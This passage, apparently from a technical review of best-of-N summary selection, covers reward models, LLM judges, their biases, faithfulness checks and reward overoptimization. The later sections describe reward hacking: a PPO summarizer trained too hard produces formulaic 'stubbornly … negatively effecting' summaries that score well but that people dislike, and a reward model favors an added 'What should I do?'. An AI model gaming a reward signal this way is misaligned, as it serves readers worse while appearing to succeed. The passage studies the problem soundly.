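Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated summaries of 50 CNN and Daily Mail articles for factuality, informativeness and fluency on a scale of 1 to 5. Three annotators rated each set. The summaries came from BART, an older and much smaller model than those in current chat products. Without selection, the summaries averaged 4.56 across the three criteria. ConSUM with FENICE raised the average to 4.63, consensus alone gave 4.57, and ConSUM with FIZZ lowered it to 4.48.

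Soetedjo and colleagues conclude that annotators consistently preferred their system's summaries, but the ratings show a weaker preference. A gain of 0.07 is equivalent to raising one rating in fourteen by a point, and one of the three selectors made the results worse. On factuality, the property the method targets, only the FENICE version beat the unselected summaries, by 4.87 to 4.79. Ratings were already close to 5, so selection had little room to help, and the effect might be larger with a base model that made more mistakes. When the annotators ranked the summaries instead of rating them, the FENICE version and consensus alone came out ahead.

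The reported agreement among annotators also looks stronger than it is. For each article, Soetedjo and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each pair of the three annotators and kept only the highest. These averaged 0.70. Choosing the best-agreeing pair inflates the result the same way best-of-N inflates a selector's score. Three people ranking five summaries at random would average roughly 0.3 by this method, rather than zero.

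The human-written references came last, with an average rating of 3.92. They did especially badly on informativeness, scoring 3.32 compared with 4.19 for the unselected summaries. On this dataset, a method can therefore beat the reference without being good, and readers may not want a summary that resembles the reference.

*SCURank* (2026) also used human raters, but to compare models trained on ranked summaries. The researchers ranked candidate summaries with two methods, SCURank and GPTRank, and trained a separate model on each set of rankings. Three annotators per article compared the two models' summaries of 30 CNN and Daily Mail articles and 30 from another news dataset, XSum. They rated the SCURank model higher on every criterion, most clearly on completeness. SCURank's rankings apparently made better training data, but nobody compared the chosen summaries with unselected ones.

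### Selection scored by word overlap

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) selects among candidates by consensus alone. It measures how many single words, word pairs and word triples any two candidates share. It then links the candidates in a network, with stronger links between more similar texts, and cuts the network in two where the links are weak. It keeps the larger part and repeats the process until no clean cut remains, then returns the candidate with the greatest total similarity to the others remaining. A variant, ModeX-Lite, discards unrepresentative candidates every 100 tokens during generation.

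Choi and Li tested it on 300 CNN and Daily Mail articles with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but no people rated the summaries. They compared it with three alternatives: having each model revise its own summary four times, using a language-model judge to choose a candidate, and ordinary best-of-16 with a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The scores below measure overlap with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

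| Method | Qwen, ROUGE-1 | Qwen, ROUGE-L | Llama, ROUGE-1 | Llama, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single summary | 32.95 | 20.17 | 33.97 | 21.30 |
| Self-refinement | 29.76 | 18.22 | 23.97 | 15.28 |
| Judge, N = 4 | 32.91 | 20.09 | 34.33 | 21.48 |
| Judge, N = 16 | 32.68 | 19.72 | 34.54 | 21.60 |
| Reward model, N = 16 | 33.46 | 20.49 | 35.68 | 22.25 |
| ModeX, N = 16 | 34.28 | 21.06 | 35.79 | 22.70 |
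| ModeX-Lite, N = 16 | 35.78 | 21.89 | 35.57 | 22.80 |

The reward model's picks scored 0.5 ROUGE-1 points above the average single summary for Qwen and 1.7 points above it for Llama. That average varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.36 for Qwen and 0.49 for Llama, so the gain for Qwen is not much larger than the noise. The judge's picks scored about half a point above the average for Llama but slightly below it for Qwen, where giving the judge 16 candidates instead of 4 did not help.

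Choi and Li also tried choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity, the one whose words were most predictable under the model. For Qwen, this method's four summarization scores in their table match ModeX's to two decimal places. Two different selectors are unlikely to produce that result, so I suspect a copying error.

The low scores for self-refinement are weak evidence against revising summaries. The prompt was the same for summaries, code and mathematics, and its request for "Better explanations or solutions" fits a news summary poorly. The model also received no outside feedback on the flaws in its text.

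These scores don't show that readers would prefer ModeX's picks to the reward model's. ROUGE measures how close a summary is to the references, and annotators ranked those references last in the study by Soetedjo and colleagues.

ROUGE also closely resembles ModeX's selector. ModeX picks the candidate that shares the most words and phrases with the other candidates, and ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference. Wording that most candidates have in common often comes straight from the article, so it is more likely to appear in the reference as well. Both methods give a low score to an accurate paraphrase with unusual wording.

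Shared wording does not seem to fully explain why consensus selection finds summaries closer to the reference. Choi and Li replaced word overlap with a similarity score from Sentence-BERT, a model that represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers. With Qwen and 16 candidates, ROUGE-1 fell from 34.28 to 33.82, which still kept about two thirds of the gain over a single summary. The gains also persisted in larger Qwen models. With eight candidates, ModeX raised ROUGE-L from 19.90 to 20.66 at 14 billion parameters and from 20.03 to 20.87 at 32 billion.

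Choi and Li acknowledge that if a model usually makes the same mistake, their consensus method can select and reinforce it. This weakness can easily go unnoticed in a reference-based score averaged over 300 articles. In the roommate example, suppose 12 of 16 candidates turn "she'll pay once she starts her new job" into a refusal to pay. ModeX would probably return one of those 12, while a selector that checks each candidate against the post could still choose one of the other four.

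## How good must the selector be?

A best-of-N selector has to rank summaries of the same document. In the normal model, the share of a perfect selector's gain that it achieves equals its correlation with true quality among those summaries. In one set of tests on chat responses, language-model judges achieved from under a fifth to over two thirds of the perfect selector's gain, and best-of-4 started to become useful at a correlation of about 0.4. Developers more often report a selector's agreement with people across many documents, which can be much higher.

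### Kinds of selector

The reward model in the 2020 TL;DR experiments takes a post and one candidate summary and outputs a single number. This score can take almost any value, so different candidates rarely tie, and it can reflect small differences between similar summaries. But it mixes coverage, accuracy, style and whatever else influenced the labelers. In the roommate example, we can't tell from candidate C's score of 2.1 whether it scored well because it mentioned the court or because it was long.

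A language model can also score a summary by answering a question about it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question "Is the above an excellent summary of the given text?" The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

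This score is as fine-grained as a reward model's, but the training labels are cruder. In each pair people compared, the preferred summary was labeled "Yes" and the other "No", so a good summary that narrowly lost got the same label as a terrible one. The cruder labels did no visible harm to accuracy. On 500 validation posts, the "Yes" version picked the summary people preferred 73.4% of the time, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary reward model built on the same network and 72.6% for a version that answered "A" or "B". The standard errors are about two points, so the results don't show that any of the three designs is better.

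An LLM judge needs no training on preferences. Its developer describes a good summary in a prompt and asks for a grade, perhaps from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. Asking for separate grades for coverage and accuracy makes the choice easier to inspect. The main weakness is that coarse grades leave many candidates tied.

Asking a judge which of two candidates is better avoids most ties and lets it compare them directly, but its answer can depend on their order in the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they contradicted themselves by picking the first summary both times for 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

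The judges usually favored whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Letting them answer "equal" and adding a reflection step reduced the inconsistency by 44% to 65%. The summaries in each pair were similar in length and content, which made the choices hard, but candidates sampled from a single model are often just as similar.

A selector that compares pairs must also pick one winner from the results. It could compare every candidate with every other and return the one with the most wins. In principle the choices could form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Cycles were rare in the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, occurring in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries on which a judge's choices did not depend on order.

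A model can also read the whole list of candidates and pick the best. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to do this for mathematics and programming problems. Each training example had 2 to 16 candidate solutions, at most half of them correct, and the model earned a reward for choosing a correct one.

On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, a random candidate was correct 38% of the time, and at least one of eight was correct 60% of the time. Before training, the mathematics version of the model chose no better than random. After training, its choices were correct 54% of the time, most of the possible improvement. It also chose well among solutions from models larger than the one that wrote its training examples.

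Reading all the candidates together lets a model notice where they disagree, though a long list may not fit in its input. Training data is a harder problem for summarization. Programs can check mathematical answers but can't reliably pick the best summary, so the reward would have to come from human choices or another imperfect selector.

### Agreement across prompts and within them

A judge's grades can correlate well with people's across many posts just because some posts are easier to summarize. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg measured the size of this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each. GPT-5 graded every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg treated the dataset's existing quality labels as true quality but acknowledged that they are only a proxy.

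The correlation between grades and labels was 0.47 across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation was between prompts (74% for the grades and 81% for the labels), so a judge could get a respectable overall correlation largely by recognizing which prompts had good responses.

Landesberg measured the usefulness of the judge's choices by recovery, the share of the possible gain that selection achieves:

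$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best candidates} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Each quality is an average over prompts. Random choice has a recovery of 0%, and perfect choice has 100%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

The paper illustrates the problem with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector returns the first. A random choice has an expected quality of 0.7425, so the possible gain is 0.1575. If the judge gives all four the same grade, it chooses at random and, on average, recovers none of that gain.

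In the same example, a judge that narrows the choice to the best two candidates and then picks at random would average 0.80, a recovery of about 37%. A judge that always picks the second-best candidate would have a recovery of −27%, which is worse than chance. It correctly ranks its choice above two others, but almost all the gain comes from finding the one outstanding candidate.

GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, so many candidates tied. In a trial on 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge grade each response five times and averaged the results. This broke most of the ties for first place but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so ties were not the only problem.

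Five other judges graded responses to a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, which is close to what the normal model predicts. The overall correlation ranks the judges correctly, but as an estimate of recovery it is 11 to 23 points too high. It may therefore help a developer choose between judges tested on the same data but give a poor idea of how much best-of-N will gain. All five models now have successors, and GPT-5.2 did much better than the others, so current judges can probably recover more than these five did.

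The choice of test candidates can also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four candidates.

Those four came from two Llama models, one of them under two different sets of instructions. Ordinary best-of-N draws all its candidates from one model with one prompt, which may make them harder to tell apart. In a pilot that sampled this way, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. The pilot used just 24 prompts, and another language model supplied the quality labels, so the true recovery could be quite different.

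### Grades or direct comparisons?

A judge may give two responses the same grade even though it could tell them apart side by side. Landesberg tested this by having GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly, allowing ties. The judge had tied 59.8% of these pairs when grading the responses separately, but tied only 3.9% when comparing them. Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs where the grades had tied but the quality labels differed, direct comparison found the better response 78.5% of the time.

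The 61.2% is probably higher than a user of best-of-N should expect. In 500 of the pairs, one response was deliberately unhelpful, and the judge got nearly all of these right. The judge also had to choose between only two responses.

With four candidates, the results conflict. On 3,741 prompts for which Landesberg had some of the pairwise comparisons, combining them raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. But when the judge made all six comparisons for each prompt, recovery was lower than with separate grades. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with grades over 100 prompts, and GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with grades over 40. I wouldn't put much weight on those 40 prompts, because GPT-5's 79.8% with grades is so far from its 21.0% in the main test. A developer would have to test both methods on the actual task.

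None of these responses were summaries, so the recovery figures may not apply to summarization. The same gap between overall and within-document correlation can still occur in summarization.

### How often people agree about summaries

Human choices are the usual standard for a summary selector, but people often disagree. Stiennon and colleagues report that two labelers preferred the same summary 72% of the time in the training data for the 2020 reward models. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest ones. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same PPO model.

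Some of the disagreement probably comes from oversights rather than differences in taste. Taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time.

The most relevant comparisons for best-of-N are between two summaries that the same model wrote for the same post. The researchers sampled these summaries at temperature 0.7, the setting they used for best-of-N. The table shows how often each method chose the same summary as a labeler.

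| Method | 1.3B fine-tuned model | 6.7B fine-tuned model | 6.7B PPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| More copying from the post | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Greater length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The larger reward model agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did. A better selector could agree more often, though labelers' mistakes limit how much. Suppose two labelers agree 68.6% of the time, are equally accurate, and make mistakes independently. Each then picks the better summary about 80% of the time, so a perfect selector would agree with each labeler at that same rate, roughly ten points more than the reward model did.

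The reward model's rate of agreement with researchers also suggests room for improvement. On summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the larger reward model agreed with a researcher 78% of the time, about as often as a single labeler did. The majority choice of several labelers agreed with a researcher 84% of the time.

In the normal model, choosing the better of two summaries 71% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61, and 62% corresponds to about 0.38. The true correlations were probably higher, since the labelers' mistakes count against the reward model. Summaries from the PPO model were harder for the reward model to rank, and they seem to have been harder for the labelers too, although the labelers' 60.4% has a standard error of six points. The PPO summaries were better on average and may also have been more alike. A selector that works well with a weak base model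 could therefore gain less with a strong one.

### What reward models favor besides quality

To test the reward models for specific weaknesses, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers edit summaries to improve them. Other labelers then compared the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. The reward models compared the same pairs.

When the edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time, nearly the same as people (88.6%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people. These figures come from the paper's appendix; for the shortening edits, the main text gives 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. Both sets of figures show that the reward model was more biased against shorter summaries than people were.

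The reward models handled some changes of meaning well. When a summary was altered to swap people's roles, such as who lied to whom, the larger model scored the original higher 97.4% of the time. It was also sensitive to single words. When a labeler corrected "loved" to "liked" in one summary, the score rose by 0.82.

Another correction lowered the reward model's score. A labeler changed the ending of a summary about a friend who smashed the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, replacing the loss of "a good friend" with the loss of "a good phone". The 0.64 drop means the model predicted about a 65% chance that people would prefer the uncorrected version.

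Crude additions could also wrongly raise a summary's score. The larger reward model scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

The researchers also added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger model about a quarter of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where a request for advice is often important, so the smaller model had probably learned to reward the question itself.

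Language-model judges often choose longer summaries too. When Zarei and colleagues compared summaries of *Guardian* articles, the longer summary won 74% of the time when lengths varied freely, and 57% after the summarizers rewrote their drafts to about a tenth of the article's length. The rewriting reduced the average difference in length between winner and loser from 13 or 14 words to about one. We can't attribute all of the 74% to bias, because longer summaries may be better and no people judged these pairs.

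Some developers try to correct for length in the judge's instructions. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) tells its judge that adding true but secondary details "does not by itself improve coverage" and that any summary that is as long as the post fails. Limiting the candidates' length before selection is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the judge following instructions.

### More data or the right data?

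Scheurer and colleagues trained their selector on 5,000 comparisons they had collected themselves. They also trained the same network on 90,000 comparisons from the 2020 project. Their own summaries came from a newer OpenAI model than the 2020 summaries, and they hired different annotators. On their own 500 validation posts, the selector trained on 5,000 comparisons was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the one trained on 90,000.

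The gap is uncertain. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, and on a smaller set of 200 posts the two selectors were almost level, at 69.5% and 69.0%. The reverse test gives clearer evidence that each selector did better on data like its training data. On test data from the 2020 project, the selector trained on that project's comparisons was right 69.3% of the time, against 61.9% for the one trained on the newer 5,000 comparisons, with standard errors of only 0.2 points.

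More data from the same source did help. Scheurer and colleagues got 53.4% accuracy with 100 of their own comparisons, barely better than guessing, and 67.2% with 1,000. In the 2020 project, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, 18 times as many comparisons from the same source would add four to five points. The selector trained on the older dataset was instead almost five points behind on the 500 newer posts, so the different source seems to have lowered its accuracy there by about nine points.

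Changing the type of document mattered less in another test. Stiennon and colleagues tried their Reddit-trained reward models on news summaries without further training. The larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 66.9%. Here the labelers came from the same project. The results may differ because a selector transfers more easily to new documents than to people with new instructions or tastes, but neither experiment separated these factors.

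### Can selectors detect factual errors?

A selector trained on people's choices favors accurate summaries only as far as those choices do. When Scheurer and colleagues asked annotators to describe the most important flaw in each summary, 77% of the comments were about coverage and only 16% about accuracy. A selector could therefore match people's choices quite often by detecting missing information, without being good at detecting false statements.

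The judge in the experiment on political summaries had this weakness, and was barely better than chance at picking the more faithful summary. A judge can check coverage mostly by looking for the main points, but to check faithfulness it has to compare every statement in the summary with the source, because one wrong name or verb can make a statement false.

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) covers several ways to automate this check. One is to ask a model whether the source implies the summary, contradicts it or does neither. Another is to generate questions, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers. Malin and colleagues find that language models used as evaluators often match human judgments better than the alternatives.

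Automatic methods for detecting unfaithful summaries still make many mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges and specialized detectors on four sets of summaries that people had checked for errors. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. Guessing gives 50%. The best method, GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step, averaged 77.4%.

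On FaithBench, the hardest of the four sets, OpenAI's o3-mini had the best result, 68.8%. FaithBench has 75 articles, each summarized by ten different language models. It uses articles on which existing detectors disagreed, so the errors are harder to detect than usual.

o3-mini's accuracy as a judge on FaithBench rose to 84.0% when Tamber and colleagues showed it the other nine summaries of the same article, with people's notes on their errors. It still accepted 74 of 396 unfaithful summaries. Best-of-N could use this method only if someone had already annotated other summaries of the same document, which is impractical for most new documents.

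Specialized training may be a better option. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect unfaithful text and explain its decisions. The model outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks, and it is small enough to check many candidates.

A judge is also more likely to make a mistake somewhere in a longer summary. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 28.6%. If errors are independent, a judge with a 12% error rate would get every sentence right in about half of five-sentence summaries. A TL;DR summary has only one or two sentences, so a mistake is less likely.

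Language-model judges can distinguish accuracy from good writing to some extent. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), language models graded human and machine summaries separately on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. They consistently rated the human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but several of the summarizing models matched or slightly beat the human writers on coherence and conciseness. If the judges had only rewarded polished prose, the faithfulness grades would probably have been closer. This doesn't show that the judges could find the errors in a particular summary.

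A developer can instruct the selector to put accuracy first. *OpenGenAlign* (2025) uses a prompt for comparing summaries that makes faithfulness the main criterion and coverage the second. A developer can also reject candidates that fail a separate factual check and use a preference-based selector to choose among the rest.

Even a weak check can help. Suppose that 20% of candidates contain a factual error, and that the check correctly classifies 69% of both faithful and unfaithful summaries, about the best balanced accuracy on FaithBench without annotations. The accepted summaries would then include faithful ones making up 55.2% of all candidates and unfaithful ones making up 6.2%, so the error rate among the remaining candidates would fall from 20% to about 10%. The final summary could still be wrong more than 10% of the time if the preference-based selector favors the remaining errors,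 as may have happened with candidate C in the roommate example.

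## When does the top-scoring summary get worse, and what prevents it?

Drawing more candidates makes the chosen summary worse when the selector gives its highest scores to bad summaries. Such summaries are unlikely to appear in a small set of candidates but likely to appear in a large one. As N grows, the winning score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. The decline doesn't show in the scores, so finding a safe N requires human ratings or another trusted measure of quality.

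### How a larger N finds the selector's errors

A candidate can win because it is good and the selector scores it accurately, or because the selector scores it too high. Each extra candidate adds another chance of either. As N grows, a candidate also needs a higher score to win, so the outcome depends increasingly on what kind of summary gets the selector's highest scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

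In an invented example, one in every 200 summaries from a base model ends with a dramatic question that the post's author never asked. The reward model scores these summaries above all others, but readers would rate them two standard deviations below average. The reward model ranks all the other summaries perfectly, and their quality follows a normal distribution.

| N | Chance that a flawed summary appears | Average true quality of the winner (standard deviations) |
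|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.97 |
| 16 | 8% | 1.48 |
| 64 | 27% | 1.15 |
| 512 | 92% | −1.61 |

Quality peaks at about 1.5 standard deviations, near N = 22, although the average winning score keeps rising through N = 512. By then, most posts get a summary with an invented question, and the average winner is much worse than a random candidate.

This reward model would look excellent in ordinary tests. It picks the better of two random summaries about 99% of the time, because only one pair in 100 contains a flawed summary. But best-of-512 picks the highest-scoring of 512 summaries, so it effectively searches for the flawed ones that the model overrates.

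Real reward models have similar flaws. The smaller reward model from the 2020 TL;DR project often gave a summary a higher score after researchers added "What should I do?" to it. Reward models learn from comparisons of typical summaries, which give them little information about how to score unusual ones.

### Shrinking gains and falling quality

The top-scoring summary from a large set is usually worse than its score suggests, but this alone doesn't make a larger N harmful. In the normal model, the gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in score, so more candidates always help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this gap between score and quality regressional Goodhart in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They attribute falling quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a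 pattern that holds for typical outputs breaks down for extreme ones. For example, rewarding length may work for typical summaries, but strong selection then favors the longest candidates, including those whose extra words add nothing.

Very large scoring errors that are independent of quality can erase the gain from best-of-N, but they can't make it worse on average than picking a random candidate, because when two summaries have the same error, the better one still scores higher. The average winner can be worse than a random candidate only if the errors raise the scores of bad summaries more than those of good ones, as in the example with the dramatic question.

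### A summarizer pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues found that their summarizer got worse when they optimized it too strongly against a reward model. They used PPO to train several versions against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. Labelers compared each version's summaries with summaries written by the posts' authors. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

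The researchers published samples from a version with a KL divergence of 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a dishonest roommate follow nearly the same template, in which someone "stubbornly" does something, this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the writer begs for help. The summaries still convey the rough gist, but the model had evidently learned wording that raised its score on almost any topic.

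Best-of-N can't move this far from the base model. By the KL formula, it would need about $10^{109}$ candidates to reach 250 nats, and the 2,048 candidates in the project's best-of-N experiment reach only 6.6. The clearest decline in that experiment came from selecting by ROUGE. Because best-of-N can only return text that the base model writes unaided, its failures are likely to look more ordinary, such as a fluent summary with an invented detail. The PPO result shows that people can dislike summaries that a reward model scores highly, but it doesn't show how many candidates are too many.

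### A formula for the peak

Finding the peak with human judges is expensive because the differences are small and each value of N needs many comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold reward model, and treated its scores as true quality.

1. A base model answered a wide range of instructions, and the researchers formed 100,000 pairs of answers.
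2. In each pair, they marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these choices.
4. They used the smaller reward models as selectors for best-of-N and measured the gold scores of the winners.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score from best-of-N closely follows

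$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly the selector's errors reduce it later. R is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then tested it by predicting results for N up to 60,000.

The curve's slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 147.

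| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad, with 16 candidates giving 90% of the maximum gain and 1,000 still giving 95%. But its position is very sensitive to the coefficients, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N. The peak would be at about N = 6 if β were 0.5 and at about N = 24 million if β were 0.125, so a developer who doesn't know β can't calculate a safe N.

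Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the quality of the answers they picked declined less under strong selection. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the base model mattered less. A base model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before selection and gained less from it than one with 1.2 billion. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so a stronger base model did not require a smaller N in these tests.

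The gold reward model stands in for people, so the experiment can't detect any flaw it shares with the smaller reward models. It may also reward answers that only look good, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of the work. The formula can't hold for every N, because it predicts an unlimited decline and there is a limit to how bad a summary can be. It describes the curve well within the tested range, for general instructions and these particular models, but its coefficients don't apply to TL;DR summaries.

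### How much selection can the training data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the gain itself. If a developer trains the selector on M comparisons and limits the KL divergence to K nats, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

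$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}.$$

A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M outputs. In the simplified model behind the formula, the selector learns only about those outputs. Only a fraction p of them is relevant to a new prompt, so any selector can at most find the best of about 2pM outputs. The best of 2pM normal draws is at most about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above average. The limit on KL divergence separately caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies.

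K should therefore be about ln(pM). A smaller K gives up some of the possible gain, while a larger one takes selection beyond what the data can support, where it may start to exploit errors. The KL divergence of best-of-N is about ln N − 1, so the safe number of candidates, N, should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The maximum gain grows far more slowly. Going from 5,000 comparisons to 90,000, the two dataset sizes Scheurer and colleagues used for their selectors, would raise it by only about 15% if all the data were relevant.

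This result doesn't tell a developer which N to choose. Aouad and colleagues introduce p as a stylized measure of how much prompts overlap, and a developer can't measure it directly. Their upper limit on the gain and the gain they prove achievable also leave a wide range for N. The achievable gain comes from a selector that uses its M comparisons to rank only about √(2M) outputs against one another. For 90,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper limit corresponds to about 490,000 candidates and the achievable gain to about 1,200. That gap matters a great deal to someone choosing N, even though the gains differ by a factor of only about 1.4.

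The experiments support the slow growth in the gain. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to generate up to 300,000 preferences, then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on different amounts of this data. For each smaller model, they tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. With the smallest reward models, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the preferences.

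These results concern the height of the peak and don't test whether the N at the peak grows in proportion to M. The researchers increased the amount of data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so collecting more comparisons for the same prompts might help less.

### Is best-of-N the right way to use a flawed selector?

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that another selection rule can get better results than best-of-N from the same selector, even with the best N. They measure success by the average true quality of the output, and the selector's error by ε, the square root of the average squared difference between score and true quality across the base model's outputs.

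Best-of-N makes any output at most N times as frequent as it is in ordinary sampling. If the reward model's average squared error on ordinary samples is ε², its average squared error on the selected summaries can therefore be as large as Nε², and its typical error as large as √N × ε. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, the typical error can reach 0.1 for N = 4 and 0.5 for N = 100. A small N limits these errors, but the samples may not include a good summary.

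Because N controls both risks, best-of-N can't fully reduce one without increasing the other. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, even the best N loses quality in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for the best possible method. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and we ignore the constants, best-of-N loses 0.01 and the best possible method loses 0.001.

Best-of-N works better when good outputs are not too rare under the base model. If an ideal model writes no output more than C times as often as the base model does, best-of-N comes close to the best possible result when N is somewhat larger than C. For long texts, however, C can be enormous.

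Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion under different assumptions. Adam Block is an author of both papers.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true quality | High win rate against the base model |
| Selector's error | Squared difference between score and true quality | How often score and true quality order a pair of outputs differently |
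| Best-of-N with the best N | Can fall short of the best possible method | Matches the best possible method |
| Best-of-N with too large an N | Overoptimizes | Overoptimizes |

The two papers also measure the distance between the base model and the ideal model differently. Their results don't contradict each other, but Sriraman and Block attribute the shortfall in the earlier paper to its assumptions. They argue that their own assumptions are closer to practice, where reward models learn from comparisons and nobody observes true quality as a number.

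Which result matters more depends on how harmful a serious mistake would be. The win rate counts a summary slightly worse than the alternative the same as one that reverses who lied to whom, so a method could have a high win rate while occasionally returning something disastrous. If readers only need to prefer the summaries on the whole, Sriraman and Block's result is reassuring. If rare errors are very harmful, average quality is the better goal, and the weakness that Huang and colleagues identify is more relevant.

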